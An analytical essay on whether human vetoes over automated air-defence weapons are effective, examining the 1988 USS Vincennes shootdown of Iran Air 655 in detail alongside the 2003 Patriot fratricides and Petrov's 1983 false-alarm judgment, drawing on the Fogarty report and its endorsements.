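# Human vetoes over automated combat systems: the Vincennes, Patriot and Petrov cases

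## What a veto over an automated weapon is, and when it counts as effective

Air-defence systems detect aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down. Since the Second World War, computers have taken over more and more of the steps between detection and firing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces use such systems. Two of the best known are the American systems Aegis, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the U.S. Army first fielded in 1984. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI's policy paper on AI in warfare, notes that under defined conditions both can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot.

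Armed forces generally keep a person in a position to stop an automated weapon from firing. That person holds a formal veto, the assigned power to stop or refuse an action that an automated system recommends or is about to take. Someone can hold this power without being able to use it well. The Vincennes, Patriot and Petrov cases are relevant to this difference.

On 3 July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. That summer, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported leaked findings that the crew had misread the radar data and passed the mistake on to Captain Will Rogers III, who ordered the launch.

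In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery, and the F-18 flew into the path of an interceptor fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The military calls an attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

No weapon was fired in the third incident. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, received a satellite warning that the United States had launched missiles. He correctly reported it to his superiors as a false alarm.

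The people in these three cases held different powers. On the Vincennes, Aegis fired at the airliner only after Rogers ordered it to, and he was judging what his crew told him, not a machine's recommendation. Patriot crews sometimes had to approve a launch and sometimes could only stop one. Petrov controlled no weapon. He judged a warning, and other people would have decided what to do about it. The word "veto" describes the Patriot crews' power exactly and that of Rogers and Petrov more loosely.

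### From radar contact to launch

When a radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and classification. The object may be classified, for example, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Bode and Watts explain that Patriot's computer classifies a track by its flight profile and by details such as its point of origin. The computer can therefore classify an aircraft as a missile if the aircraft's path fits the stored description of a missile.

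The U.S. Army field manual *FM 44-100-2* lists classification (what an object is) and identification (whose it is) as separate functions of the Patriot radar. The usual tool for identification is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The battery or ship sends out a radio query, and a transponder aboard the aircraft answers with a code in one of several modes, some military and some civil. A correct military code is good evidence of a friend, but IFF cannot identify a foe, because a missing reply could mean either an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

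Patriot has separate settings for identifying targets and for firing at them. A 1987 U.S. Army manual describes automatic and manual modes for identification, and automatic and semi-automatic modes for engagement. A crew can therefore make the final decision to fire but base it on the computer's identification of the target.

Rules of engagement, the orders that set out who may fire at what and on what grounds, can also shift a veto from one person to another without any change to the equipment. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the second shootdown in 2003, the U.S. Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to engage anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's later effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance.

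### Consent and exception

A veto comes in two forms. Under consent, nothing fires until a person agrees. Under exception, the system fires unless a person objects.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight, as Hawley's diagram of the process shows. The modes use the same screens and missiles but differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

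Engineers often describe the operator's role in terms of a control loop. Hawley calls an operator "in the loop" when he keeps selected key functions and makes all or most of the decisions, and "on the loop" when the system runs by itself while he sets goals, watches and intervenes if necessary. Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Writers call the human "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene.

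Writers use the labels inconsistently, though. Bode and Watts, in a table of five levels of control, put a weapon that needs human approval before each attack "on the loop", while Hawley and most others would put it "in the loop". A finer scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan avoids this problem by describing what the computer does. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce its ten levels in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to object and then goes ahead. If the operator freezes, the computer therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

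The hardware also doesn't determine whether an operator has a veto by exception or a veto by consent. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, which is a veto by exception. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call on each target, a procedure that makes it a veto by consent.

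People accept management by exception mostly for its speed. The terms come from research on automation in aviation, where *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent. The pilots gave control as their main reason. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. In air defence, time is often short and the workload high, but the task is rarely less critical. Hawley, a critic of the automatic mode, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly.

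A system that needs human consent to act is not necessarily safer than one that acts unless a human objects, because people can consent without noticing a problem. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports an experiment in which 30 pilots each flew eight descents. In every descent, either an air traffic control clearance contained goals that could not be met together, or the aircraft's automation carried out the clearance wrongly. The pilots could refuse, but they often did not notice the problem, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the error was in how the automation carried out the clearance.

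Intervening only by exception has its own problem, because it is hard to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers a series of incidents in an imagined future system where aircraft choose their own paths and the controller steps in only when something goes wrong. Stepping in early looked attractive but was hard to justify and added to the controller's workload, and stepping in late was no easier.

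Bode and Watts argue that when an air-defence system works at machine speed, a requirement for approval becomes in practice a short window for objecting. That seems right about the quality of the decision but wrong about the default, since an operator who does nothing prevents the shot when approval is required and permits it when the operator can only object. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) ask whether a human controls a hypothetical weapon that chooses its own targets and leaves a person very little time to override it. Their answer depends on whether the person can *actually* use the override. They also quote an American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any.

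### The test

Because the form of a veto does not tell us whether it works, a better test is whether the operator would have decided differently if the system, or the reports that reached him, had been wrong. If they were in fact wrong, the test is whether he would have decided differently if they had been right.

An effective veto is a formal veto whose holder would probably use it when the system or the reports are wrong, and leave it unused when they are right. A veto is hollow if its holder would decide the same way in both situations, whether by approving every engagement or by refusing every one. In a missile attack, refusing every engagement is no better than approving every one. Many real operators fall somewhere between these extremes, catching some errors but also stopping some justified engagements. The value of such a partial veto depends on how common real threats are and how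 much harm each kind of mistake does.

Diligence alone doesn't make a veto effective. An alert and conscientious officer will still make the same decision in both situations if everything he can see is the same.

That last point is where the questions to ask of each case come from. For a decision to depend on whether the system is right, something has to reach the operator that differs between the two situations. He has to take it in before the matter is settled, give it proper weight against the system's output, and be able and willing to act on it. If he manages none of this, the default decides for him. Hence five questions:

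1. What independent evidence did he have? Independent evidence is information about the target whose errors do not come from the same source as the system's errors. Looking at the same track a second time does not count. A camera may: Bode and Watts mention the Crotale, a short-range system with an infrared camera that can show whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

2. How much time did he have? The Vincennes decided to fire four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar. Patriot operators in automatic mode have a few seconds in which to object. What matters is the time left for checking, once the operator has noticed that there is something to check.

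3. What was the default outcome? This includes what he believed it to be. A Patriot battery in automatic mode cannot fire while its launchers are on standby, and will fire at a classified threat once they are made ready. An officer who forgets the mode may take himself to be preparing for a decision when he has already made it, which is what Hawley thinks happened before the F-18 was lost.

4. How well did his trust match the system's reliability? Hawley describes failure in both directions. Before 2003 the Army's stance was that crews should trust Patriot without question. But a crew that trusts it too little, and insists on checking each track during a mass missile attack, could be overwhelmed. Good calibration means doubting the system most in the situations where it errs most, which requires knowing what those situations are.

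5. What authority did he have, and what penalties did he face? A person may see the error and lack the standing to act on it, or expect to suffer for doing so. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark held his fire against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 of his crew. Officers in the Gulf the next year knew that. Penalties for failing to check or stop a shot have been less certain. After the Vincennes shootdown the Defense Secretary withdrew a letter of censure proposed for the officer whom investigators had faulted for not verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not terminated the engagement. Hawley thought it unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

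Bode and Watts propose a shorter list. They consider human control over a weapon meaningful only if the operator understands how the system picks targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around him. He must also be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it, and to abort the attack. This list covers evidence and trust well, and time by implication, but it leaves out the default outcome and the penalties. An operator could meet all of these conditions and still allow a bad shot because stopping it would end his career.

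### Good vetoes and good luck

A veto can lead to the correct outcome without being effective. If a Patriot operator falls asleep at his console as a friendly Tornado approaches, the aircraft survives in semi-automatic mode because nobody authorises the shot, but it is shot down in automatic mode. The operator contributed nothing in either case, and in semi-automatic mode he would also have let a real missile through. Similarly, an operator who refuses to fire out of carelessness or on a coin toss will sometimes save an airliner, but this is no evidence that he could tell an airliner from an attack.

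A crew can have a good record even if its veto is ineffective. Patriot made eleven engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, and two of them shot down friendly aircraft. If the other nine targets were real missiles, a crew that approved every engagement would have been right nine times out of eleven.

In all three cases the system or the reports were wrong, so nobody saw how the same men would have responded to a true warning. One bad shot does not prove that a veto was ineffective, since an operator who catches most errors will still miss some. Petrov's correct call, taken alone, could mean that he was able to recognise a false alarm or that he would have called any alarm false. To tell which, we would need to know whether he would have had the same grounds for doubt if the missiles had been real.

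## Vincennes: a decision made on second-hand reports

The computers aboard the Vincennes recorded the radar's measurements and most of the crew's button presses, second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the shootdown, could therefore compare what the sensors had measured with what the crew remembered seeing and saying. The crew's accounts differed from the recordings on the aircraft's identity and on whether it was climbing. His findings make up most of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each attached an endorsement, a letter in which a superior approves or amends the findings. Both cleared Captain Rogers, but they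 disagreed on whether he might have held his fire if his crew had got the facts right.

### Seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were pursuing Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The two ships opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Rogers directed the fight from the combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles. The tactical action officer, who ran the battle against the boats, sat on his right, and his adviser on air threats, an officer with the call sign Golf Whiskey, sat on his left. Four minutes into the gun battle, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military shares with civil airlines.

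| Iranian time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar picks up the aircraft over the runway |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | Identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Adviser tells headquarters the ship will fire at 20 miles; another officer suggests an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
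| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Crew soon begin to report a descent |
| 10:24:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | First of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

Crist counted 7 minutes and 5 seconds between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of the aircraft for about four minutes before that decision, or 3 minutes and 40 seconds by Fogarty's estimate. Accounts that put the decision four minutes after radar contact have confused when Rogers learned of the aircraft with when the ship detected it. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision as the aircraft closed to ten miles. Rogers did not want to let it come much closer because his missiles were less likely to hit at shorter range and Iran's air-launched Maverick missiles could reach a ship from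 13 miles.

Rogers could not give even those four minutes to the aircraft. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of the ship's two guns. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Crist found that Rogers was preoccupied with the boats and the jammed gun for the last three minutes and kept his screen on the boats throughout.

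Critics blame Rogers for part of this pressure. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, relates that he had taken the ship 50 miles off her assigned station that morning, until a superior countermanded the move. He turned back towards the strait when a gunboat fired near his helicopter, and the chase took him into Iranian waters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* argues that a slower approach could have given him more time to assess the situation. The airliner covered about six miles a minute, so a ship 20 miles further from the airfield would have had about three more minutes to assess it, but Rogers had already lost that time when the airliner took off.

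### How the airliner became an F-14

The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Standing orders required them to treat every track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so one of them gave the airliner that label, based only on its origin, as soon as it crossed the coast. Crist later ordered the task force to correct the guidance.

At 10:20 the identification supervisor, a petty officer, read a military IFF reply, Mode II code 1100, on a unit called the remote control indicator. Intelligence reports had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. The airliner had not sent the code, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

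The Fogarty report reconstructs the mistake from the unit's settings. An operator selects a track and sets a range gate, which fixes the distance from which the unit takes replies. The operator has to move the gate by hand to follow the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway at Bandar Abbas, but he left the gate over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew out of the gate while the unit went on picking up replies from the airfield. That day a layer of air over the sea was also carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered a query from a ship more than 40 miles away. Nobody could confirm which aircraft sent the reply, but Crist found the explanation plausible.

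Aegis had its own IFF equipment, which queried each air track once a minute in both military and civil modes. It received only a Mode III reply from this aircraft, with code 6760, which the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned to the flight. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III. The tactical information coordinator, another petty officer, queried the aircraft again after the F-14 announcement and got only Mode III, but he still believed that it was an F-14.

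Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes, so a Mode III reply did not rule out a fighter. But the crew treated a military code as a sign of an F-14 and gave no weight to its absence. An aircraft that has just sent a military code will probably send it again when asked, so when the second query did not return one, the crew had a reason to doubt the first reading.

The announcement then spread by word of mouth. The Navy had designated the voice circuit for a few senior coordinators, but many other operators had joined it that morning. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) describes static, garbled speech and voices too faint to make out. Several people believed they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence team report an F-14 as well. The team's operator denied it, though Fogarty thought the team had probably given the first alert. If the denial was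 true, the crew's only source was one misread code, although they thought they had two.

An assistant who had heard the announcement typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen. Rogers could now read the supervisor's guess alongside the course and speed measured by radar.

The crew also had a timetable that listed Iran Air 655 for 9:50 that day, and the supervisor consulted it when the track appeared. According to Dotterway, he ruled the flight out because it was 27 minutes late. Cox adds that the room was dark and that a time-zone difference confused the reading. The timetable was independent evidence, but the crew could use it to identify an airliner only if the flight was on time.

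### What the screens showed

Rogers and his two senior officers faced four screens, each 42 inches square, which showed the area as a flat map. A symbol marked each aircraft or ship, with a line for its speed and direction. The screens could also show its range, bearing, identity and any label an operator had typed, but not its altitude in real time.

A crew member had to read altitude from the character readout, a small text display on his own console. When he selected a track, the readout listed its number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, IFF codes, tracking quality, bearing and range. No arrow or word showed whether the altitude was rising, so he had to remember the figure and compare it with a second reading some seconds later. In the 22 seconds before the first missile left the ship, the airliner's altitude rose from about 12,370 feet to 12,950, a change of less than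 five per cent.

Crist thought that a quick look at the readout would have exposed the false report of a descent. That is true only for someone who remembered that the aircraft had been at 11,000 feet, and so could see from a reading of 12,400 that it was not diving. A man who had been watching gunboats would have had no earlier altitude to compare with the reading.

The map on the adviser's screen also showed the air corridor as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner was well inside it, a little over three miles from the centre, but appeared to be off course. Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centre, and he treated the distance as evidence that this aircraft was not an airliner.

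At least one officer worked out that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers had placed the officer who kept the log of events behind the people using the large screens, where he could see all the screens and the adviser's character readout. The U.S. Naval Institute identifies the officer who spoke up as Lieutenant William Montford, who was right behind the captain. At 10:21 he saw the aircraft rising slowly at 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

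Nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label, and nobody seems to have asked Montford for his reasons. Rogers received Montford's two-word conclusion without the observation behind it, while the screen still showed the F-14 label and the crew spoke of the F-14 as a fact.

### The descent that did not happen

The altitudes reported to Rogers were correct until 10:23:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, and towards the end he was shouting. He later testified that he broke in on the circuit at every gap because he feared the officers were forgetting the aircraft while they fought the boats.

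His own readout would have shown a steady climb. Investigators suggested several causes for his report of a descent, including combat stress and confusing the range and altitude figures. Three other crew members supported his account, but Crowe doubted they had reached it independently. If they had heard the descent reported on the circuit before they looked for it, their agreement added little support to his account.

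Some of the later memories were certainly wrong. Several men recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or near the moment of firing, and the ship's message that evening gave the same figure, but the recorded altitude was then above 12,000 feet. Fogarty traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling past that height. This may explain what the crew remembered, but it cannot explain warnings that the coordinator gave before the launch.

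The adviser reported the descent to Rogers as fact. By Crist's account, he made no attempt to check the character readout directly in front of him. Crist adds that the adviser did not normally work from his readout, because he thought the operators were better trained to read one. The adviser explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these men and found them reliable. The computers did not preserve which tracks he, Rogers and the tactical action officer had selected, so the evidence on this point is his testimony.

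Trust of this kind is normal on a warship. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check all the data in a battle, and that a captain has to rely on his team. This argument applies better to Rogers than to the adviser, whose job was to assess the air picture for him. Even Crowe wrote that someone in the adviser's position should confirm a report of falling altitude, especially when it arrives just as the captain is about to fire.

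Rogers had removed another check when he reorganised the room for the Gulf. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator normally ran the air picture, but Rogers moved his best anti-air officer to the seat beside him and left the coordinator's console to an inexperienced man, who mostly just operated the buttons. The officer beside Rogers had to talk to headquarters by radio about both the boats and the aircraft. Fogarty thought this made that officer less able to assess the aircraft himself.

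According to the computer log, a missile operator asked more than 20 times for permission to point a guidance radar at the aircraft, but the new coordinator did not complete the sequence that would have allowed it. He kept pressing the wrong buttons until three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key.

Rogers commanded by negation, meaning that his officers acted on their own judgment unless he overruled them. He held a veto by consent over the missiles, since only he or the tactical action officer could release them. His control over how the target was described was closer to a veto by exception, because his crew's account of the aircraft stood unless he challenged it. His own screen was showing the boats, so he had little information with which to challenge that account.

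### Holding fire at 20 miles

At 10:21 the adviser told the task force's headquarters that an F-14 was approaching and that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The task force commander agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The commander was a second person with a formal veto, but he could not have caught the mistake because he had no usable live data link and his information about the aircraft came from the ship that had misidentified it.

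When the aircraft reached 20 miles, the adviser asked to engage, but Rogers held off. The ship's receivers had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft, and he wanted electronic confirmation that it was a fighter. He waited for more than a minute, despite his own announced plan, so he was not approving shots by reflex.

The evidence he waited for could not show that the aircraft was harmless, because the ship could well detect no radar from either a fighter or an airliner. Detecting a fighter's radar would have confirmed the threat, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. An airliner carries a weather radar, but this one was climbing with its nose up, and the ship was unlikely to detect the narrow beam.

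The unanswered radio warnings were just as ambiguous. The Fogarty report counts five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, while Cox counts seven and three. Staff who briefed arriving ships had told them that on the military frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The airline pilot could have heard the other warnings only if he was listening to the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought he probably was not, since he was busy with the climb and talking to air traffic control. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, only one warning left no doubt which aircraft it was meant for. The frigate USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

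Rogers also ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. A military pilot can detect such a beam and may turn away, but airliners do not normally carry the receiver needed to detect it. The adviser later said that the aircraft seemed to veer towards the Elmer Montgomery after this order. Because of the coordinator's mistakes, the Vincennes assigned a radar to the aircraft only after Rogers had turned the key. The aircraft's recorded course stayed within about ten degrees throughout the flight.

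The ship's computers already held the useful evidence, which was a civil code with no military one and a steadily rising altitude. In his memoir, which the U.S. Naval Institute quotes, Rogers wrote that just before firing he requested another check of the code and that his crew reaffirmed the military reading. If so, he was right to ask, but the people he asked had already made the mistake.

He also had strong reasons to expect an attack. His ship would not fire a missile unless he acted, but he believed that one might soon hit it. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The rules of engagement required him to positively identify an aircraft as hostile before firing, unless it showed hostile intent. The task force's orders added that the force did not intend "to absorb a first attack", and everyone knew about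 the attack on the USS Stark.

Recent experience also suggested a military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges the task force had issued in the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But these figures covered only the aircraft that ships had chosen to challenge. Airlines had scheduled ten flights out of Bandar Abbas that Sunday, while F-14s had been flying one patrol a day from there.

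### Would the truth have changed his mind?

Crowe reviewed the crew's errors one by one and concluded that none was critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He thought the false military code mattered little because an attacker could send a civil code or none, as Iranian fighters had done in April. An attacker could also hide in an air corridor. He called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake, but an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have come down to attack, and he thought it unlikely that the correct altitude alone would have been decisive.

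Crist disagreed about the altitude. He thought the adviser's last report, that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Fogarty similarly wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system, and that altitude is one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about when Rogers heard of the descent. According to Crist, the adviser reported an attack profile and a rapid descent during the last minute and forty seconds. Crowe puts the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. His figure fits better with Fogarty's finding that the altitude reports were correct until 10:23:45, 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. If Crowe is right, the false report came so late that Rogers may have nearly made up his mind already.

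The pause at 20 miles offers some support to each side. Rogers already knew that the aircraft had been labelled an F-14, was closing on the ship and had not answered warnings, yet he fired only after a report that it was descending, which favours Crist. But by then the aircraft was also some eight miles closer and nearing the range at which Rogers believed he had to act. He might have fired whatever he heard about its altitude, especially since he had announced his intention to shoot before anyone is known to have told him of a descent.

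Crowe showed that correcting any single error might not have saved the airliner, but he did not show that correcting all of them would have failed too. If they had all been corrected, Rogers would have heard that the aircraft was climbing steadily inside an airway and sending only a civil code, and one of his officers would have been calling it a possible airliner. Crowe himself wrote that a position in an air corridor could become conclusive when combined with altitude and other evidence.

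One way to test whether Rogers had an effective veto is to suppose that the reports were true and the aircraft was an F-14 diving at the ship. He would have heard almost everything that he did hear, apart from Montford's remark, and he would surely have fired, as he did at the airliner. His decision therefore did not depend on which aircraft was there, and by this standard his veto was ineffective. Neither endorsement gives a reason to think otherwise.

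If Crowe was right, Rogers would have shot down the airliner even if the crew had described it correctly. The crew's mistakes would then have made no difference, but the arrangement would look worse, because accurate reports would not have prevented the shooting. If Crist was right, Rogers might have made the right decision with accurate reports, and the veto failed in the reporting between the petty officer's console and the captain. Crist's view seems more likely, because Rogers had already waited when a piece of evidence was missing, but the short time and the presumption of hostility leave real doubt.

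The two men's treatment of the adviser was consistent with these views. Crist had issued the letter of censure that the Defense Secretary later withdrew. In the copy of the report released by the U.S. Department of Defense, Crowe recommended withdrawing it because he did not consider the adviser's performance culpable. He added that such letters are supposed to be private, and this one could hardly remain so after all the publicity.

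Which repairs would have helped also depends on which of the two readings is right. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a range gate that follows the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested that the Navy consider also displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" on those screens. If the false report of a descent was pivotal, displaying that word might have prevented the deaths of 290 people.

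Rogers needed some way to establish whether the aircraft was an airliner before it came within ten miles. Air traffic controllers ashore knew that it was and were in contact with its pilot. But American ships in the Gulf each had only one radio for civil frequencies, which they kept on the distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour.

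## Explanations of the Vincennes error, and a later test of them

Since 1988 people have blamed the loss of Iran Air 655 on blind trust in a computer, on stress, on confusing equipment and on Captain Rogers. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Teaching crews to doubt their computer, for example, would do harm if the computer was right and the crew was wrong.

### Deference to the computer

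P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009), a book on military robots, presents the shootdown as a case of people deferring to a machine. In Singer's telling, Aegis displayed an icon that made the airliner look like an F-14, and the crew trusted the computer over hard data that showed otherwise.

This contrast between the data and the computer is mistaken, because the computer system, Aegis, had recorded the climb and the civil code correctly. The F-14 label came from a petty officer who attached a stray military code to the wrong aircraft, and an assistant typed the label onto the large screen. Identifying types of aircraft was a job for people. Admiral Crowe pointed out in his endorsement, which the U.S. Department of Defense released with the Fogarty report, that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it.

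Aegis could mark some tracks as hostile automatically, but the rule that the Fogarty report describes applied only to unidentified aircraft at 55,000 feet or higher, flying at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner was at 13,500 feet and flying at about 380 knots when the first missile hit it.

Singer's version is partly right, because an officer glancing up at the typed "F-14" could easily have taken it for the computer's own finding. The supervisor who started the error had also believed a machine, in that he read a genuine code off a small display. But the officers around Rogers relied mostly on each other, and Fogarty thought a captain using only the computer's information might not have fired.

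Singer's point about the setting is better supported. He notes that the Navy designed Aegis to fight Soviet bombers in the open North Atlantic, whereas the Gulf was full of airliners. Rochlin's working paper on the case similarly describes American warships in the Gulf as designed, armed and trained for the open ocean. Crowe partly agreed, conceding that a ship operating close to an enemy airfield loses much of the main advantage of Aegis, the extra time its long-range radar gives users.

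### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the crew's memories differed from the recordings. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who reported the descent, had shown "scenario fulfillment". A person in this state is so sure of what is happening that he unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

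The coordinator still believed the aircraft was an F-14 even after his own query returned only a civil code. The aircraft then flew towards the ship and ignored warnings, as an attacker might. An attacker would also be expected to dive, and the coordinator reported that it was diving. Crist's endorsement quotes the explanation that under stress the mind "may reject incongruent data". Fogarty added that the coordinator thought the officer at the anti-air warfare console was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead himself, and the others accepted his reports.

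Many of the crew's errors made the flight look more like an attack. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, followed by a descent. The system recorded it at 8,400 feet and climbing at that range. An air controller remembered 7,700 feet at 15 miles, but the recorded altitude was 11,000. The identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots, about 65 knots too high. Other mistakes don't fit this pattern. The aircraft took off to the southwest, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, at least four people testified that it had taken off to the northeast, which would have carried it away from the ship.

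Rogers never accepted that stress had distorted his crew's judgment. In August 1988 a Navy medical team spent three days with the crew, and he asked the team how five people at five consoles could have seen something that the recordings contradicted. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes the team's answer from Rogers's memoir. The team accepted that expectation can lead people to misinterpret data, but called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced operators would share the same misperception. It also judged the crew fit for further operations.

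Two months later, five psychologists testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association and gave the opposite explanation. They attributed the error to predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress, made worse by complex technology. Roberts found this surprising because the psychologists were working from the Fogarty report and its endorsements, while the Navy's team had met the crew.

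The medical team's objection is strong only if the five formed their belief independently, and Crowe had already doubted that they did. An operator who told investigators that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet also told them that his console had no altitude display, so he must have been repeating what he had heard. The witnesses also had time to be influenced by each other's accounts. Formal hearings began ten days after the shootdown, and on the first evening the ship had sent out a message giving the false altitude and speed.

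Scenario fulfillment is therefore a good explanation of how a false report spread and why nobody checked it, but it explains less well where the report came from. The coordinator's expectation of a dive does not explain how a display of 12,000 feet and rising became a report of a descent. Fogarty suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the coordinator may have called out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes. The range of an approaching aircraft always falls, so anyone who made that mistake would have heard a steady descent. The coordinator might also have swapped the two figures himself. A calm operator could make either mistake, though a crew that was not expecting an attack would have been more likely to notice it.

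### Two aircraft, one number

Rogers blamed the false descent on the equipment. The ships in the Gulf shared their radar tracks over a data link called Link 11, and each track had a four-digit number so that every ship could refer to the same aircraft in the same way. Dotterway, who wrote her thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School with Rogers's cooperation, sets out how a change of number could have misled him:

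1. At 10:17 the Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474. The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, detected the same aircraft and soon reported it over the link as 4131.
2. At 10:18 Aegis matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 for the airliner and released 4474 for other use. It did this automatically, and no alert drew the operators' attention to the change.
3. The destroyer USS Spruance, outside the Gulf, happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman.
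4. At about 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and passed on the jet's track. The number 4474 was now back in the Vincennes's computers, attached to a different aircraft.
5. At 10:22, with the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. He got the figures for the jet and answered that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

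The ship's recordings confirm much of this. They include the change of number and the arrival of the Manchester's track, which the Manchester had marked as a friendly strike aircraft. They also show that an operator at a fire-control console called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. That track was 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so the evidence for Rogers's question and the answer to it is his own account.

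Cox, writing as head of the Navy's history office, tells the story as fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the mix-up as one possible explanation and examines how much it could have contributed.

Dotterway tried to test it statistically. She found a correlation between recorded altitude and range of only -0.293 with the reading for 4474 and -0.997 without it, meaning that the other points lay almost on a straight line as the airliner climbed towards the ship. She took this as support for Rogers. But the calculation can't show that anyone aboard mistook one aircraft for the other, only that the 4474 reading belonged to another aircraft, which was already clear from its distance of 110 miles.

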